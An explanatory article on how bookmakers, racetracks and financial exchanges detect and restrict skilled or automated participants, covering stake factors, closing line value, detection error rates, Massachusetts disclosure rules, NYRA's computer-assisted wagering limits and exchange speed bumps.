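# How Markets and Platforms Detect and Exclude Highly Capable Automated Agents

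## What does it mean to detect and exclude an automated agent?

Some customers of bookmakers, stock exchanges, advertising auctions, websites and online games are partly or wholly computer programs. Some of these programs are better than the people around them at finding badly priced bets, reacting quickly to news or playing chess. The institutions that host them have developed ways to recognise such participants (detection) and to limit, slow, charge or remove them (exclusion, taken broadly). Sports betting offers some of the clearest examples.

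Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, describe what happened to their own betting accounts. They wrote a program that collected 32 bookmakers' odds on football matches, starting five hours before kick-off. The program estimated the probability of each result from these odds alone, by taking the inverse of their average, and then subtracted 0.05 to allow for the bookmakers' commission. It recommended a bet if any bookmaker's odds were higher than the inverse of the corrected probability.

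Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.00, so a winning $1 bet returns $2. The raw estimate of the probability of a home win is 50%, and the corrected estimate is 45%. At 45%, a bet breaks even at odds of 1/0.45, or about 2.22, so the program would recommend a bet with a bookmaker offering 2.30. In the ten years of results analysed, home teams at that average price won about 47% of the time, so a bet at 2.30 would make a profit of roughly 7 cents per dollar staked. A person then opened the bookmaker's site, checked that the price was still available, and staked $50.

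Over five months, 265 of these bets made $957.50, a return of 8.5%. By then the bookmakers had begun to limit the stakes. Sportingbet would take no more than $1.25 on one bet and Betway no more than $10.45. Some bets also had to wait for "manual inspection", and the researchers gave up. Other customers have fared worse. BBC News' *Banned from the bookies* reports that Neil Smith, a Yorkshire teacher, had lost around 450 online accounts, and that one bookmaker allowed Smith a bet of 10 pence on a horse at 4/1, which could have won 40 pence. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* showed in October 2026 that the practice continues.

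The researchers' profit by itself was weak evidence of skill. They combined their real bets with an earlier run of practice bets, 672 in all, and calculated that random picks would have done as well about one time in 11. The prices they took were much stronger evidence, and a bookmaker can judge a price before the match finishes. Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker, likewise told the gambling trade publication InGame that in the short term, beating the price matters more than winning the bet.

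### What an institution can observe

Evidence about a participant comes in three kinds. One is a signal of identity, which indicates who or what the participant is. Examples are a document, a device, or a cryptographic signature that a program attaches to its requests. The house rules of WynnBet (2023), written for Massachusetts, bar people from betting as agents or proxies for others, and a bookmaker can enforce that rule only if it learns whose money is being bet.

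A signal of manner is evidence from how a participant acts, such as its typing, its timing or the pattern of its orders. InGame describes a betting group whose members fill in the same bet, wait, and submit it together on cue, because the odds may last only one to ten seconds. Several accounts making the same bet within a few seconds look unusual whether the bet wins or loses.

A signal of result is evidence based on how well a participant performs, such as its profit or the quality of its prices or moves. Kaunitz and colleagues' bets produced this kind of signal.

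An institution can ask for an identity document before the first transaction and can watch someone type within seconds, but results take a while to accumulate. Results are also harder to disguise. People can lend or forge an identity, and a program can be made to act more like a person, but a skilled participant who deliberately does badly gives up some of the gain.

In the football case, a human was using the mouse and keyboard, so neither an identity check nor a program monitoring those inputs would have revealed the machine, whose contribution showed only in the choice of bets.

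### Automated and superior are different properties

The football case does not seem to be one of bookmakers catching a bot, since Kaunitz and colleagues report no complaint about their software. For comparison, the researchers simulated a bettor that picked matches and outcomes at random and always took the best odds available. It was as automated as their own strategy, but over 56,435 simulated bets of $50 it lost $93,563 on average, while their strategy made $98,865. A bookmaker that objected to software as such would have had reason to exclude both, but few bookmakers would want to lose a customer like the random bettor.

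In the opposite case, a platform restricts someone who may not be using automation at all. Canadian Thoroughbred's *When would a player bet a $1.90 exactor?* describes a city bus driver who won $25,000 in 18 months, partly on 50-cent triactors, which are bets on the first three horses in the correct order. The article mentions no software, but the betting company suddenly restricted the driver, refusing a $2 bet and accepting one of $1.90.

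A participant's skill is separate from whether it is automated, and many institutions act only on skill. In betting, for example, customers who consistently got better odds than the final ones before the event were more likely to have a reduced stake factor, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025). A stake factor is the share of the normal maximum bet that a bookmaker lets a given customer place. The analysis did not include whether a person or a program had chosen the bets.

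Bookmakers have a great deal of experience in finding customers who cost them money, and some of those customers use programs. But finding costly customers is different from finding programs, which limits what the betting record can show about detecting automated agents.

### What an institution can do about it

Once an institution has flagged a participant, it has roughly seven responses to choose from:

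- Ban the participant. In data that the UK Gambling Commission gathered in 2025 on almost 15 million accounts, bookmakers had closed 2.23% of active accounts, according to SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions*.
- Cap what it can do, as Sportingbet did with its $1.25 limit.
- Delay it. A bookmaker can hold a bet for inspection, and some exchanges impose a speed bump, a short delay on some or all orders.
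- Charge it more. Betfair, a betting exchange on which customers bet against one another, introduced an extra fee for its most consistently profitable customers in 2008.
- Place it in a separate pool. The developer of the video game Titanfall matched suspected cheats only against other suspected cheats.
- Change the rules for everyone. DraftKings, an American bookmaker, decided to cancel repeated bets made at its anonymous kiosks.
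- Require registration. European Union law obliges investment firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulator.

Institutions often use several of these responses on the same participant. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the UK data, notes that many customers have their stakes cut before the bookmaker closes their account for good. Customers know when they have been banned, but they may have to guess whether they have been capped or delayed. When the bus driver phoned the company to ask about the restrictions, he was told only that everything appeared to be normal.

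Institutions tend to resort to rule changes when they cannot tell their customers apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) describes a case in which DraftKings limited a customer's bet to $300, but such a limit has little effect at a machine that does not identify customers. DraftKings therefore introduced a policy that applied to bets rather than customers. It would pay the first winning bet, cancel the duplicates and refund their stakes. Jeffrey Benson, operations manager at the Las Vegas bookmaker Circa, called this "free-rolling your customers", a free roll being a bet that one side can win but cannot lose.

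Washington's official betting operation, GambetDC, went further and restricted every customer because of one skilled bettor. Card Player, a gambling magazine, reports that a 27-year-old former data scientist noticed that GambetDC's odds often differed from those of national bookmakers. The bettor staked more than $1 million over time at GambetDC's kiosks, which asked for no account details. Because GambetDC had no way to identify the bettor and limit only that person's wagers, it eventually limited wagers across its whole platform.

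### Why exclude anyone?

A bookmaker's main reason for exclusion is adverse selection, the loss a price-setter suffers because better-informed parties trade mainly when the price is wrong. A price-setter here is anyone, including a dealer on a financial exchange, who posts a price and lets others decide whether to accept it.

Suppose a bookmaker sets odds on ten matches. Nine include its usual margin and earn it an average of $5 per $100 staked, but it misprices the tenth and loses an average of $5 per $100. A casual customer who bets $100 on every match earns the bookmaker $40 on average. A customer who can spot the mistake bets $1,000 on the tenth match and costs the bookmaker $50 on average. Both customers stake $1,000, so the difference comes entirely from which matches they bet on. The bookmaker's general accuracy gives it little protection, because the informed customer ignores the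 nine matches it priced well.

The informed customer doesn't need to know more about football than the bookmaker. Kaunitz and colleagues' program had less information and only compared prices. They also point out that bookmakers sometimes offer odds above fair value on purpose, to attract customers or to draw money to one side of a match when too much has been bet on the other. Such an offer may pay for itself if ordinary customers take it up, but lose money if a program takes it up every time.

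A price-setter that faces informed customers can try to set more accurate prices, widen its margin for all customers, or treat some customers differently. Bookmakers defend the last option, telling BBC News that they restrict a minority of customers so that good odds stay available to everyone. Kaunitz and colleagues compare it to bait advertising, in which a seller promotes goods it does not mean to supply. Both descriptions could be accurate, because excluding informed customers makes good odds cheaper to offer but leaves those odds open only to people who are unlikely to profit from them.

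Other institutions exclude automated agents to limit congestion, protect advertising revenue, or keep the site fair to other users. A program that loads thousands of pages takes up server capacity that the owner pays for and that people using the site also need. An AI browsing agent uses a language model to operate a web browser and carry out tasks for a user. When it looks up a hotel, nobody sees the advertisements on the page, so either the site earns nothing from the visit or an advertiser pays for a view that did not happen. A chess player who loses to a hidden computer has a grievance even if the site has lost no money, and the site will lose money if enough such players leave.

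A platform's reason for excluding agents determines what its detector has to find. A website worried about congestion needs to know whether a visitor is a machine, and a crude program that reloads the same page all night causes more congestion than a clever one. A bookmaker needs to know whether a customer is skilled. Chess sites have the hardest job of the three because they want strong players but must identify those whose strength comes from a computer.

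### Why an accurate detector can still be wrong half the time

All of these detectors make mistakes, and the usual way of stating their accuracy doesn't show how many. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate participants that a detector wrongly flags. Whether a rate of 1% is low depends on how many of the participants are legitimate.

A website might have 10,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents and 9,900 are people. A detector that catches 99% of agents and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag 99 agents and 99 people, so half of the visitors it flags would be people.

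Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. People outnumber agents by 99 to 1, so a small error on the large group produces as many flags as near-perfect performance on the small one. In general, if agents are a share *b* of visitors, the detector catches a share *t* of them, and its false positive rate is *f*, then the proportion of people among those it flags is (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bt*]. The same detector gives very different results as *b* changes:

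| Agents among 10,000 visitors | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |

A site with 1% agents would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than in the example, for only one flag in a hundred to fall on a person. That target gets easier to meet as agents become more common, provided they do not also become harder to tell from people.

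The harm from detection errors depends on what a site does to the visitors it flags. If it only makes them wait two seconds or solve a puzzle, it can perhaps tolerate being wrong about half of them. If it closed their accounts on the same evidence, it would exclude one customer for every agent.

In practice, even counting the errors can be difficult. Wiggin reports that about 47% of restricted betting accounts in the UK were in lifetime profit, compared with 25% of all active accounts. SBC News reports that bookmakers had restricted 4.31% of active accounts in some way. Together, these figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and about 3% of the others. Profitable accounts were more likely to be restricted, but more than half of the restricted accounts were not in profit.

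Some of those may not be false positives. A skilled bettor can be behind for months through bad luck. Bookmakers may also have been looking for something else. In Vixio's *Operators Explain Wagering Limits To Massachusetts Regulators*, company representatives say that limits often follow from a customer's behaviour and not from wins and losses. One regulator was nonetheless concerned about casual bettors being caught by controls designed for others. Outsiders cannot work out an error rate without an agreed definition of which customers a bookmaker is entitled to restrict.

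Mistakes can also last. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission compared the same accounts six months apart and found that most customers' stake factors had stayed the same, even where the quality of their bets had changed substantially. One possible new rule its staff listed would require bookmakers to review every limited customer by hand twice a year.

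## How do bookmakers find and restrict winning bettors?

A bookmaker starts assessing a customer from the first few bets, before the customer has won or lost much. Jeremy Kolman, a lawyer for the American bookmaker BetMGM, told a public meeting of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2024) that the traders who manage the company's betting also decide whose limits to cut. Asked to define the "advantage players" they look for, he said there was no specific definition. The traders weigh many kinds of behaviour together. Bookmakers keep the weights secret, but companies have told regulators and customers enough to show roughly what goes into a profile.

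### What goes into a profile

The odds a customer takes are the most informative evidence of skill. Bookmakers adjust their odds as team news arrives and bets come in, so the final odds before the start contain more information than earlier ones. Closing line value is how much better a bettor's odds were than these final odds. For example, a customer who took 2.10 on a team whose final odds were 2.00 did 5% better. Anyone can do this once, but a customer who does it regularly is probably finding mistakes before the bookmaker corrects them.

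A bookmaker can also compare its odds with its rivals' at the time of a bet. Someone who bets only when a bookmaker's odds are the highest available may be practicing arbitrage, backing every outcome with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit. If two bookmakers each offer 2.10 on opposite players in a tennis match, betting $100 on each player costs $200 in total and returns $210 whoever wins.

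Bookmakers also consider which markets a customer bets on. Thousands of people bet on the result of a big football match, and their bets help correct the odds. Few bet on the number of corners in a second-division match, so a mistake in those odds can last. According to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, BetMGM has warned customers that playing "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits. Cory Fox of FanDuel, another large American bookmaker, told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that the company reviews the types of market and bet a customer chooses as well as the outcomes.

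Traders also look at when and how a customer bets. Some people bet from the stadium, or on word from someone there, before the bookmaker's data feed shows that a point has been scored, a practice known as courtsiding. Speed can also be a sign of software. Ken Fuchs of Caesars said that the bots his company watched for were often attached to real customers' accounts, where they placed rapid bets. Stake size can also suggest arbitrage, because an arbitrage stake is calculated and may be an odd amount, while casual customers tend to prefer round numbers.

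Bookmakers can also lose money to customers who bet only on promotions. Suppose a bookmaker raises its odds from 2.00 to 2.20 on an event with a 48% chance, for stakes of up to $50. A customer who takes ten such offers at the full stake gains $28 on average. A customer who also stakes $1,000 on ordinary bets at 2.00, with the same 48% chance of winning, loses an average of $40 on those bets, which leaves the bookmaker $12 ahead.

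The last item is a link to other accounts, such as a shared device or a habit of making the same bets. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* reports that the bookmaker Fanatics told several customers their behaviour resembled that of "a network of restricted users". Bookmakers have reason to look for such links because a restricted bettor may use someone else's account, but friends who follow the same tipster could look much the same.

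Very little of this is specific to machines. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, listed four main reasons for limits: winning or beating the closing line, arbitrage, courtsiding, and, last, syndicates (organised betting groups) or automation. A single large win does not seem to be enough to trigger a limit. Fuchs said that a customer who won a significant amount after a run of losses would not worry Caesars.

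### How a stake factor works

A bookmaker sets a default maximum bet for each market, perhaps $5,000 on a major match and $200 on a minor one, and multiplies it by the customer's stake factor. A customer with a factor of 0.02 can bet $100 on the major match and $4 on the minor one. A factor above 1 raises the maximum, and in Massachusetts customers with raised limits were far more likely to have VIP status.

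One customer can have several stake factors. Jake List of DraftKings told the commission that his company tailors limits to particular behaviour and leaves the rest of the platform open to the customer. A customer who beats its basketball odds might therefore have a low limit on basketball and the normal limit on tennis.

When bookmakers limit how much a customer can bet, they usually cut the maximum sharply. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (2025), by Andrew Rhodes, chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, gives figures for the previous year. Of the accounts with a reduced stake factor, about 59% could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum, and 22% could bet no more than a hundredth. Only about 14% could bet half or more. (These shares are approximate because the published bands add up to slightly more than 100%.) In Massachusetts, about 70% of limited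 accounts could bet less than a quarter of the default limit.

Rhodes points out that the effect of a lower betting limit depends on how much the customer wants to bet. Someone who stakes $10 at a time will never notice a cut from $5,000 to $500, but someone who follows a program's recommendations and stakes $1,000 at a time will notice at once.

A very low factor has an advantage over a ban because the bookmaker still sees the customer's bets. Fox told the commission that limited customers' bets continue to go through and that FanDuel gets information from them. A skilled bettor's $5 bet reveals almost as much about a wrong price as a $5,000 bet would, so the bookmaker can correct its odds while risking little money. Richard Schuetz, who heads the bettors' group Bettors Voice, said some players suspect that bookmakers sometimes reject a bet and then move the odds, which would give them the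 information without risking any money.

### Why prices reveal skill sooner than profit

Bookmakers need far fewer bets to identify a skilled bettor from closing line value than from profit, because profit depends on who wins the match, which is mostly luck from the bettor's point of view.

Suppose a bookmaker records one number for each bet, either the profit per dollar staked or the closing line value. Let μ be the customer's true average and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from bet to bet. Over *n* bets, luck typically moves the observed average by about σ/√*n*. If the bookmaker wants the average to be *z* times that far above zero before it acts, it needs μ = *z*σ/√*n*, or

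*n* = (*z*σ/μ)²

A customer with a 3% edge expects to make 3 cents per dollar bet. If the bookmaker sets *z* at 3, a customer with no edge would pass the threshold by luck about once in 740 attempts. If the customer with the edge always bets $1 at odds of 2.06 on events with a 50% chance, each bet wins $1.06 or loses $1, so σ is about 1. The bookmaker then needs (3 × 1/0.03)² = 10,000 bets, which would take nearly three years at ten a day.

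If the fair closing odds on the same bets average about 2.00, the customer's closing line value averages about 3%. This value varies between bets because odds sometimes move against the customer, but a movement of a few per cent is much smaller than the loss of a whole stake. With an assumed σ of 0.05, the bookmaker needs (3 × 0.05/0.03)² = 25 bets, which some customers place in a weekend.

| Signal (illustrative σ) | 1% edge | 3% edge | 5% edge |
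|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at even odds (1) | 90,000 bets | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| Profit at odds of about 5.00 (2) | 360,000 | 40,000 | 14,400 |
| Closing line value, odds vary more (0.10) | 900 | 100 | 36 |
| Closing line value, odds vary less (0.05) | 225 | 25 | 9 |

These figures are illustrative, and the σ for closing line value is assumed and will differ between sports. A customer with exactly the stated edge has only a 50% chance of having crossed the threshold after *n* bets. But even if the assumed σ is wrong by a factor of two, detecting an edge from the prices a customer takes requires a hundred times fewer bets than detecting it from profit at even odds.

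The bookmaker must remove its own margin from the closing odds before comparing them with the odds a customer took. If it closes both sides of a match at 1.95, the implied probabilities are 51.3% each and add up to 102.6%. Scaling them to total 100% gives fair odds of 2.00. Without this correction, a customer who took 1.99 would appear to have beaten the closing odds by 2%, although the bet loses half a cent per dollar on average.

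Closing line value also fails to detect an advantage based on information the market never learns. If a bettor hears about an injury that stays secret until kick-off, the odds don't move, so the bettor's closing line value is zero and only profits can reveal the advantage. A large edge shows up in profits fairly soon (after 225 bets for a 20% edge), but a small one could go unnoticed for years. The same is true of a forecasting model that finds something other bettors and bookmakers keep overlooking.

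The measure can also overstate a customer's skill. If a bookmaker cuts its odds in response to a customer's bet and never moves them back, the customer has beaten the closing line whether or not the bet was a good one.

### What happened to one automated strategy

A bookmaker that compares bets only with its own closing odds can miss a winning strategy, as the football experiment by Kaunitz and colleagues shows. In their first simulation, they applied their program to 479,440 matches played between 2005 and 2015 and assumed that every bet was made at the bookmaker's final odds. Every bet therefore had a closing line value of zero against those odds, but the strategy still returned 3.5%. A bookmaker that compared the bets with the average closing odds across the market would have seen the advantage immediately, because the program chose bets whose odds were above that average.

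Nobody can reliably bet at the very last price, so the researchers ran a second simulation on odds they had recorded before 31,074 matches between September 2015 and February 2016. This time the program bet between five hours and one hour before kick-off. It placed 6,994 simulated bets and returned 9.9%. The second test was also more convincing because it used newer matches. The researchers had chosen the size of their commission adjustment by trying several values, apparently on the older matches, which may have inflated the first result.

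In the second simulation, a bettor who picked matches at random but always took the best available odds made 0.2%. Choosing the best odds was enough to cancel out the bookmakers' margin, even with no skill at picking winners. A bookmaker therefore has reason to be wary of anyone who bets with it only when its odds are the best.

The researchers then tried the strategy by hand. About 30% of the odds on their screen had changed by the time they checked the bookmaker's site, but 407 practice bets still returned 5.5%. They bet real money between April and September 2016, until the bookmakers' restrictions made them stop. Besides the limits at Sportingbet and Betway, William Hill capped one bet at about $24 and Interwetten capped another at $11.11, when the researchers wanted to stake $50.

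The researchers' choice of prices is a more plausible explanation for the limits than their profit, though the bookmakers never gave one. At the odds the program favoured, a customer with an edge of 6.2%, the researchers' combined return on practice and real bets, would need about 3,100 bets to reach *z* = 3 on profit. The researchers had placed 265 real bets, spread over several companies, so their profit can hardly have alerted the bookmakers. It isn't possible to say how many bets detection took, because the researchers date the first limits to "a few weeks" after the start in one passage and "a few months" in others.

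This was in 2016, with one strategy and a small amount of money. Regulators' data give a much better picture of the whole market.

### What the British figures show

The bookmakers in the Gambling Commission's survey had restricted 4.31% of active accounts for commercial reasons, excluding measures against crime or gambling harm. Rhodes reports that 62% of these 643,779 accounts had a reduced stake factor, 52% were closed, 19% were open but could not bet, and 6% could not bet on certain markets. Some accounts were in more than one category.

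Keen bettors report much higher rates. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* describes a survey of the newspaper's readers in which 31.8% said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. Both figures could be right, partly because the regulator counted accounts while the newspaper counted people, many of whom have several accounts. If each account had an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, someone with nine accounts would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one restricted. Readers of a racing newspaper are also more likely than most customers to bet in ways that bookmakers dislike.

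Restricted accounts were nearly twice as likely to be in profit as active accounts in general, but 51.29% of them were in loss. Bad luck could explain some of these losses. By the formula above, a customer with a 3% edge at about even odds has a 38% chance of being behind after 100 bets and an 18% chance after 1,000. A bookmaker that restricts customers based on the prices they take in their first few dozen bets will therefore restrict many skilled customers while they are losing. Those customers can then no longer bet enough to recover, so their accounts may never return to profit.

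Arbitrage has a similar effect. The bettor in the tennis example makes $10 overall, but loses $100 at one bookmaker and wins $110 at the other. The first bookmaker's records show only a losing customer, though the bookmaker may have good reason to think its price was wrong.

Some of the restrictions were presumably mistakes. Alex Smith of Fanatics told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that his company had made errors, and Kolman accepted that BetMGM might classify someone who considered themselves a casual bettor as an advantage player. The British figures don't show which restricted bettors were misclassified and which were experts who had been unlucky.

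### Massachusetts and the right to an explanation

Massachusetts regulators tested the link between prices and limits directly by asking every licensed online bookmaker in the state for its customers' stake factors and closing line values. On average, the companies had limited 0.64% of accounts as of December 2024. Customers who got good prices tended to have low limits, and those who did not consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a raised limit.

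This is the best public evidence that bookmakers act on closing line value or something closely related to it. But the staff published only the direction of the relationship, so outsiders can't tell how many customers who got good prices avoided limits, or how many who got bad prices were limited. The staff also didn't test the other items in a profile.

The Massachusetts rate is not comparable with the much higher British one. Massachusetts regulators asked about everyone who had registered since betting began, which would include people who no longer bet, while the British counted only active accounts. The British total also includes account closures. Reduced stake factors alone affected 2.68% of active British accounts, about four times the Massachusetts rate.

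At the September 2024 meeting, the companies repeated the industry's usual defence, that limiting a few customers keeps odds good for the rest. They added that limits also allow more markets and higher maximum bets. Fox said that bookmakers' revenue had plummeted in Australia and Spain, where governments had set minimum bets that companies must accept, but the minutes record no figures for this. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that Gouker, who was advising the regulator, not the companies, also expected fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions if the state forbade limits.

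The argument has some force. The restricted customers hold only 0.64% of accounts, but they would bet far more if they could. Still, at least one bookmaker has tried operating without individual limits. Joe Brennan, executive chairman of Prime Sports, said that his company lets every customer bet the posted maximum and uses skilled bettors' wagers to correct its odds. Prime Sports is small and offers fewer parlays, the combination bets that large bookmakers concentrate on. This suggests that a bookmaker can do without individual limits if it sells a narrower range of bets. Schuetz drew the same conclusion about courtsiding, arguing that a company should not offer a market if its data arrive too late to price it.

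Kaunitz and colleagues had called on governments either to stop bookmakers discriminating against winners or to make them admit it. Massachusetts chose a form of disclosure in February 2026, when its gaming commission approved a rule requiring bookmakers to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them. The notice must identify the markets affected and include "a specific explanation" (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, *Revised Notice of Public Hearing*, 2026). *If You Get Limited in Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the commissioners agreed that bookmakers would have to send a new notice for each further cut and also notify people they had limited years before. One commissioner described a company's proposed explanation, "due to a business decision", as "kind of offensive".

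The rule took effect on June 1, 2026, and the first notices described the kind of behaviour that had counted against customers but did not identify the bets. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen signs of "targeting perceived market inefficiency" and another that it suspected an attempt to exploit delays in live odds. Both letters mistakenly repeated the words "indicative of". Edelstein's *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* (2026) takes this as evidence of a template.

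Commission staff allege that Fanatics failed to notify 132 limited customers between late July and early September, according to *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026).

List had warned the regulator that more detailed disclosure would help customers evade the controls. This is more plausible for some disclosures than for others. A customer who learns that the timing of their bets looked suspicious can change the timing, but a customer who learns that their prices were too good can only take worse prices, which means giving up the profit that worried the bookmaker. Keeping the price test secret therefore protects bookmakers less than they suggest.

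### Exchanges and racetracks can afford winners

A betting exchange takes a commission on bets between its customers, so it doesn't lose when one of them wins. Gouker called exchanges and similar markets the best solution to the problem of limits. But ordinary customers who keep losing to the same few experts may leave the exchange. Betfair's extra fee for its most profitable customers is one response.

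An exchange's fee on profits can leave an expert bettor with far more than a stake factor would. Suppose a bettor with a 3% edge wants to stake $100,000 a year, for an average profit of $3,000. If an exchange took a fifth of the profit (a hypothetical rate), $2,400 would remain. With a stake factor of 0.02, and assuming the bettor normally stakes the maximum, they could stake only $2,000 a year. Their expected profit would fall to $60, which hardly makes their skill worth using.

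American racetracks use a third arrangement, in which all bets of one type go into a pool. The track deducts a fixed share, the takeout, and divides the rest among the winning tickets. It earns the same percentage whoever wins, so it has an incentive to attract people who bet a lot. Some of the biggest bettors are teams that use computers to estimate each horse's chances and place large numbers of bets automatically, a practice the industry calls computer-assisted wagering. Tracks have tried to attract these teams with rebates, which return part of the takeout. A team that loses 5% of the money it bets but gets 8% back in rebates makes a 3% profit.

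Other bettors pay for this, partly through worse odds. In a pool, the payout depends on the final bets, and computer teams tend to bet at the last moment, when they have the most information. Suppose $20,000 of a $100,000 pool is on one horse and the takeout is 20%. A winning bet on that horse would pay $4.00 for each $1. If a team adds $10,000 on the horse seconds before the start, the payout falls to $2.93. Someone who bet earlier because $4.00 looked generous can't withdraw the bet.

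The New York Racing Association, which runs major tracks in the state, has restricted computer-assisted wagering teams in stages. In July 2021 it barred them from the win pool during the last two minutes before a race, according to Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*. Its chief executive, David O'Rourke, announced much broader limits in December 2025. Since February 5, 2026, these teams have had to stop betting one minute before the race in all pools without an earlier restriction (McKenna 2026, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*). The association suspended the new rule on February 6 only, for technical reasons.

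Unlike a stake factor, this rule depends on how fast and when a participant bets rather than on skill. The association treats betting as computer-assisted when it exceeds six bets per second, according to Saratoga Today's *NYRA Implements New Guardrails for Computer Assisted Wagering*. Daily Racing Form's *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions* (2026) explains the threshold as roughly the rate a sophisticated individual could reach with generally available tools. The track can apply the rule without estimating anyone's skill or judging whether a person is involved. Excellent forecasters who bet slowly can continue, as can computer teams that bet early.

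In the first results, the teams' betting fell by nearly 50%, and O'Rourke said that the money driven away had been "destructive of the customer experience". Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that the association's measure of price volatility in exacta pools, where bettors pick the first two horses in order, fell from an average of 5.95 in January to 2.59 after mid-February. This is a before-and-after comparison by the organisation that made the rule, and other things may have changed between winter and spring. But less last-minute betting should mean smaller last-minute changes in the odds, so at least part of the fall is probably due to the restrictions.

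Seven bettors have sued, alleging that computer-assisted wagering has turned American betting pools into an illegal gambling operation. The New York Racing Association and other track owners asked the court to dismiss the case, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit*.

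## How do exchanges separate fast or informed traders from the rest?

A dealer on a financial exchange faces adverse selection just as a bookmaker does, but most exchanges match orders anonymously, so the dealer can't give each customer a stake factor. The dealer posts a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a slightly higher one at which it will sell (the ask). To protect itself, it widens the gap between them (the spread), which raises costs for every customer.

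### What informed traders cost everyone else

In *Bid, ask and transaction prices in a specialist market with heterogeneously informed traders* (1985), Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom explained how wide the spread has to be. In a small version of their model, a stock is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. A fraction π of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth $101 and sell if it is worth $99. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, such as needing cash.

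Suppose a buy order arrives. If the stock is worth $101, all the informed traders and half of the others want to buy, so the probability of a buy order is π + (1 − π)/2, which equals (1 + π)/2. If the stock is worth $99, only half of the uninformed traders want to buy, and the probability is (1 − π)/2. Since the two values were equally likely beforehand, a buy order means that the stock is worth $101 with probability (1 + π)/2. The dealer's best estimate of its value is then

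101 × (1 + π)/2 + 99 × (1 − π)/2 = 100 + π

A dealer loses money on average if it sells for less than this, and loses customers to a competitor if it asks for more. The same reasoning applied to a sell order gives a bid of 100 − π.

If 20 of 100 traders are informed, the dealer buys at $99.80 and sells at $100.20. The 20 informed traders gain 80 cents each and the other 80 lose 20 cents each, a total of $16 in both cases. The dealer breaks even, so the informed traders' profit comes entirely from the uninformed ones.

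| Who trades | Informed | Uninformed | π | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 80 | 20% | $0.40 |
| Half of the informed traders leave | 10 | 80 | 11% | $0.22 |
| All of the informed traders leave | 0 | 80 | 0% | $0 |
| Half of the uninformed traders leave | 20 | 40 | 33% | $0.67 |

Removing half of the informed traders cuts the cost to everyone else from 20 cents a trade to 11. Bookmakers rely on the same effect when they defend limits.

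The model also shows that excluding informed traders makes prices less accurate. When 20% of traders are informed, a single buy order raises the dealer's estimate of the probability that the stock is worth $101 from 50% to 60%, and further orders would move its prices closer to the stock's true value. If no informed traders remain, orders contain no information, and the price stays at $100 whatever the stock is worth.

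### What the sorting devices observe

Some dealers know who their customers are, especially in currency trading. They can measure how the market price moves in the seconds after each customer's trades, a figure known as the markout, and offer worse prices to customers whose trades regularly precede a move against the dealer. The markout is the financial counterpart of closing line value in sports betting, and both reveal skill long before profits do.

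Currency dealers also use last look, which lets a dealer reject a trade after the customer has accepted the price. Suppose a dealer offers euros at $1.1000, a customer accepts, and the dealer waits 100 milliseconds. The dealer can reject the trade if the market rises to $1.1003, or complete it at a profit if the market falls to $1.0997. Customers treated this way mainly get trades that have moved against them. Some dealers avoid this bias by rejecting trades after a large move in either direction.

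Last look can catch fast traders who exploit out-of-date prices, but it also catches ordinary customers who happen to be lucky. In 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over its last look system because the bank had used it to reject trades that would have lost it money, with no real attempt to tell the two groups apart.

An exchange can use a speed bump, a short delay on incoming orders, without knowing anything about the customer. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay is symmetric, meaning it applies equally to cancellations, purchases and sales. A uniform delay alone would not change whose message arrives first, but IEX also reprices certain orders on its own computers without any delay. When a price changes on another exchange, IEX therefore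 reprices these orders before a fast trader's message gets through the coil.

IEX also uses a formula to try to predict when the best price is about to change, based on signs such as several other exchanges' quotes at that price disappearing in quick succession. While the formula signals a change, which it does for only a few seconds a day in a typical stock, IEX moves some types of order to a safer price. The formula uses only market data, so IEX doesn't need to know who is trying to trade. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged one of these order types in court and lost in 2022.

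An asymmetric speed bump delays some orders but not others. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced one for derivatives in September 2026. Kraken's *Maker Protection* explains that an order waits 20 milliseconds if it would trade at once against an offer already on the exchange. New standing offers and cancellations of existing ones go through immediately. The trader who posted the offer (the maker) therefore has 20 milliseconds to withdraw it before another trader (the taker) can accept it. The taker can't cancel its order during the delay. Otherwise it could watch the market for 20 milliseconds and trade only if the price moved in its favour.

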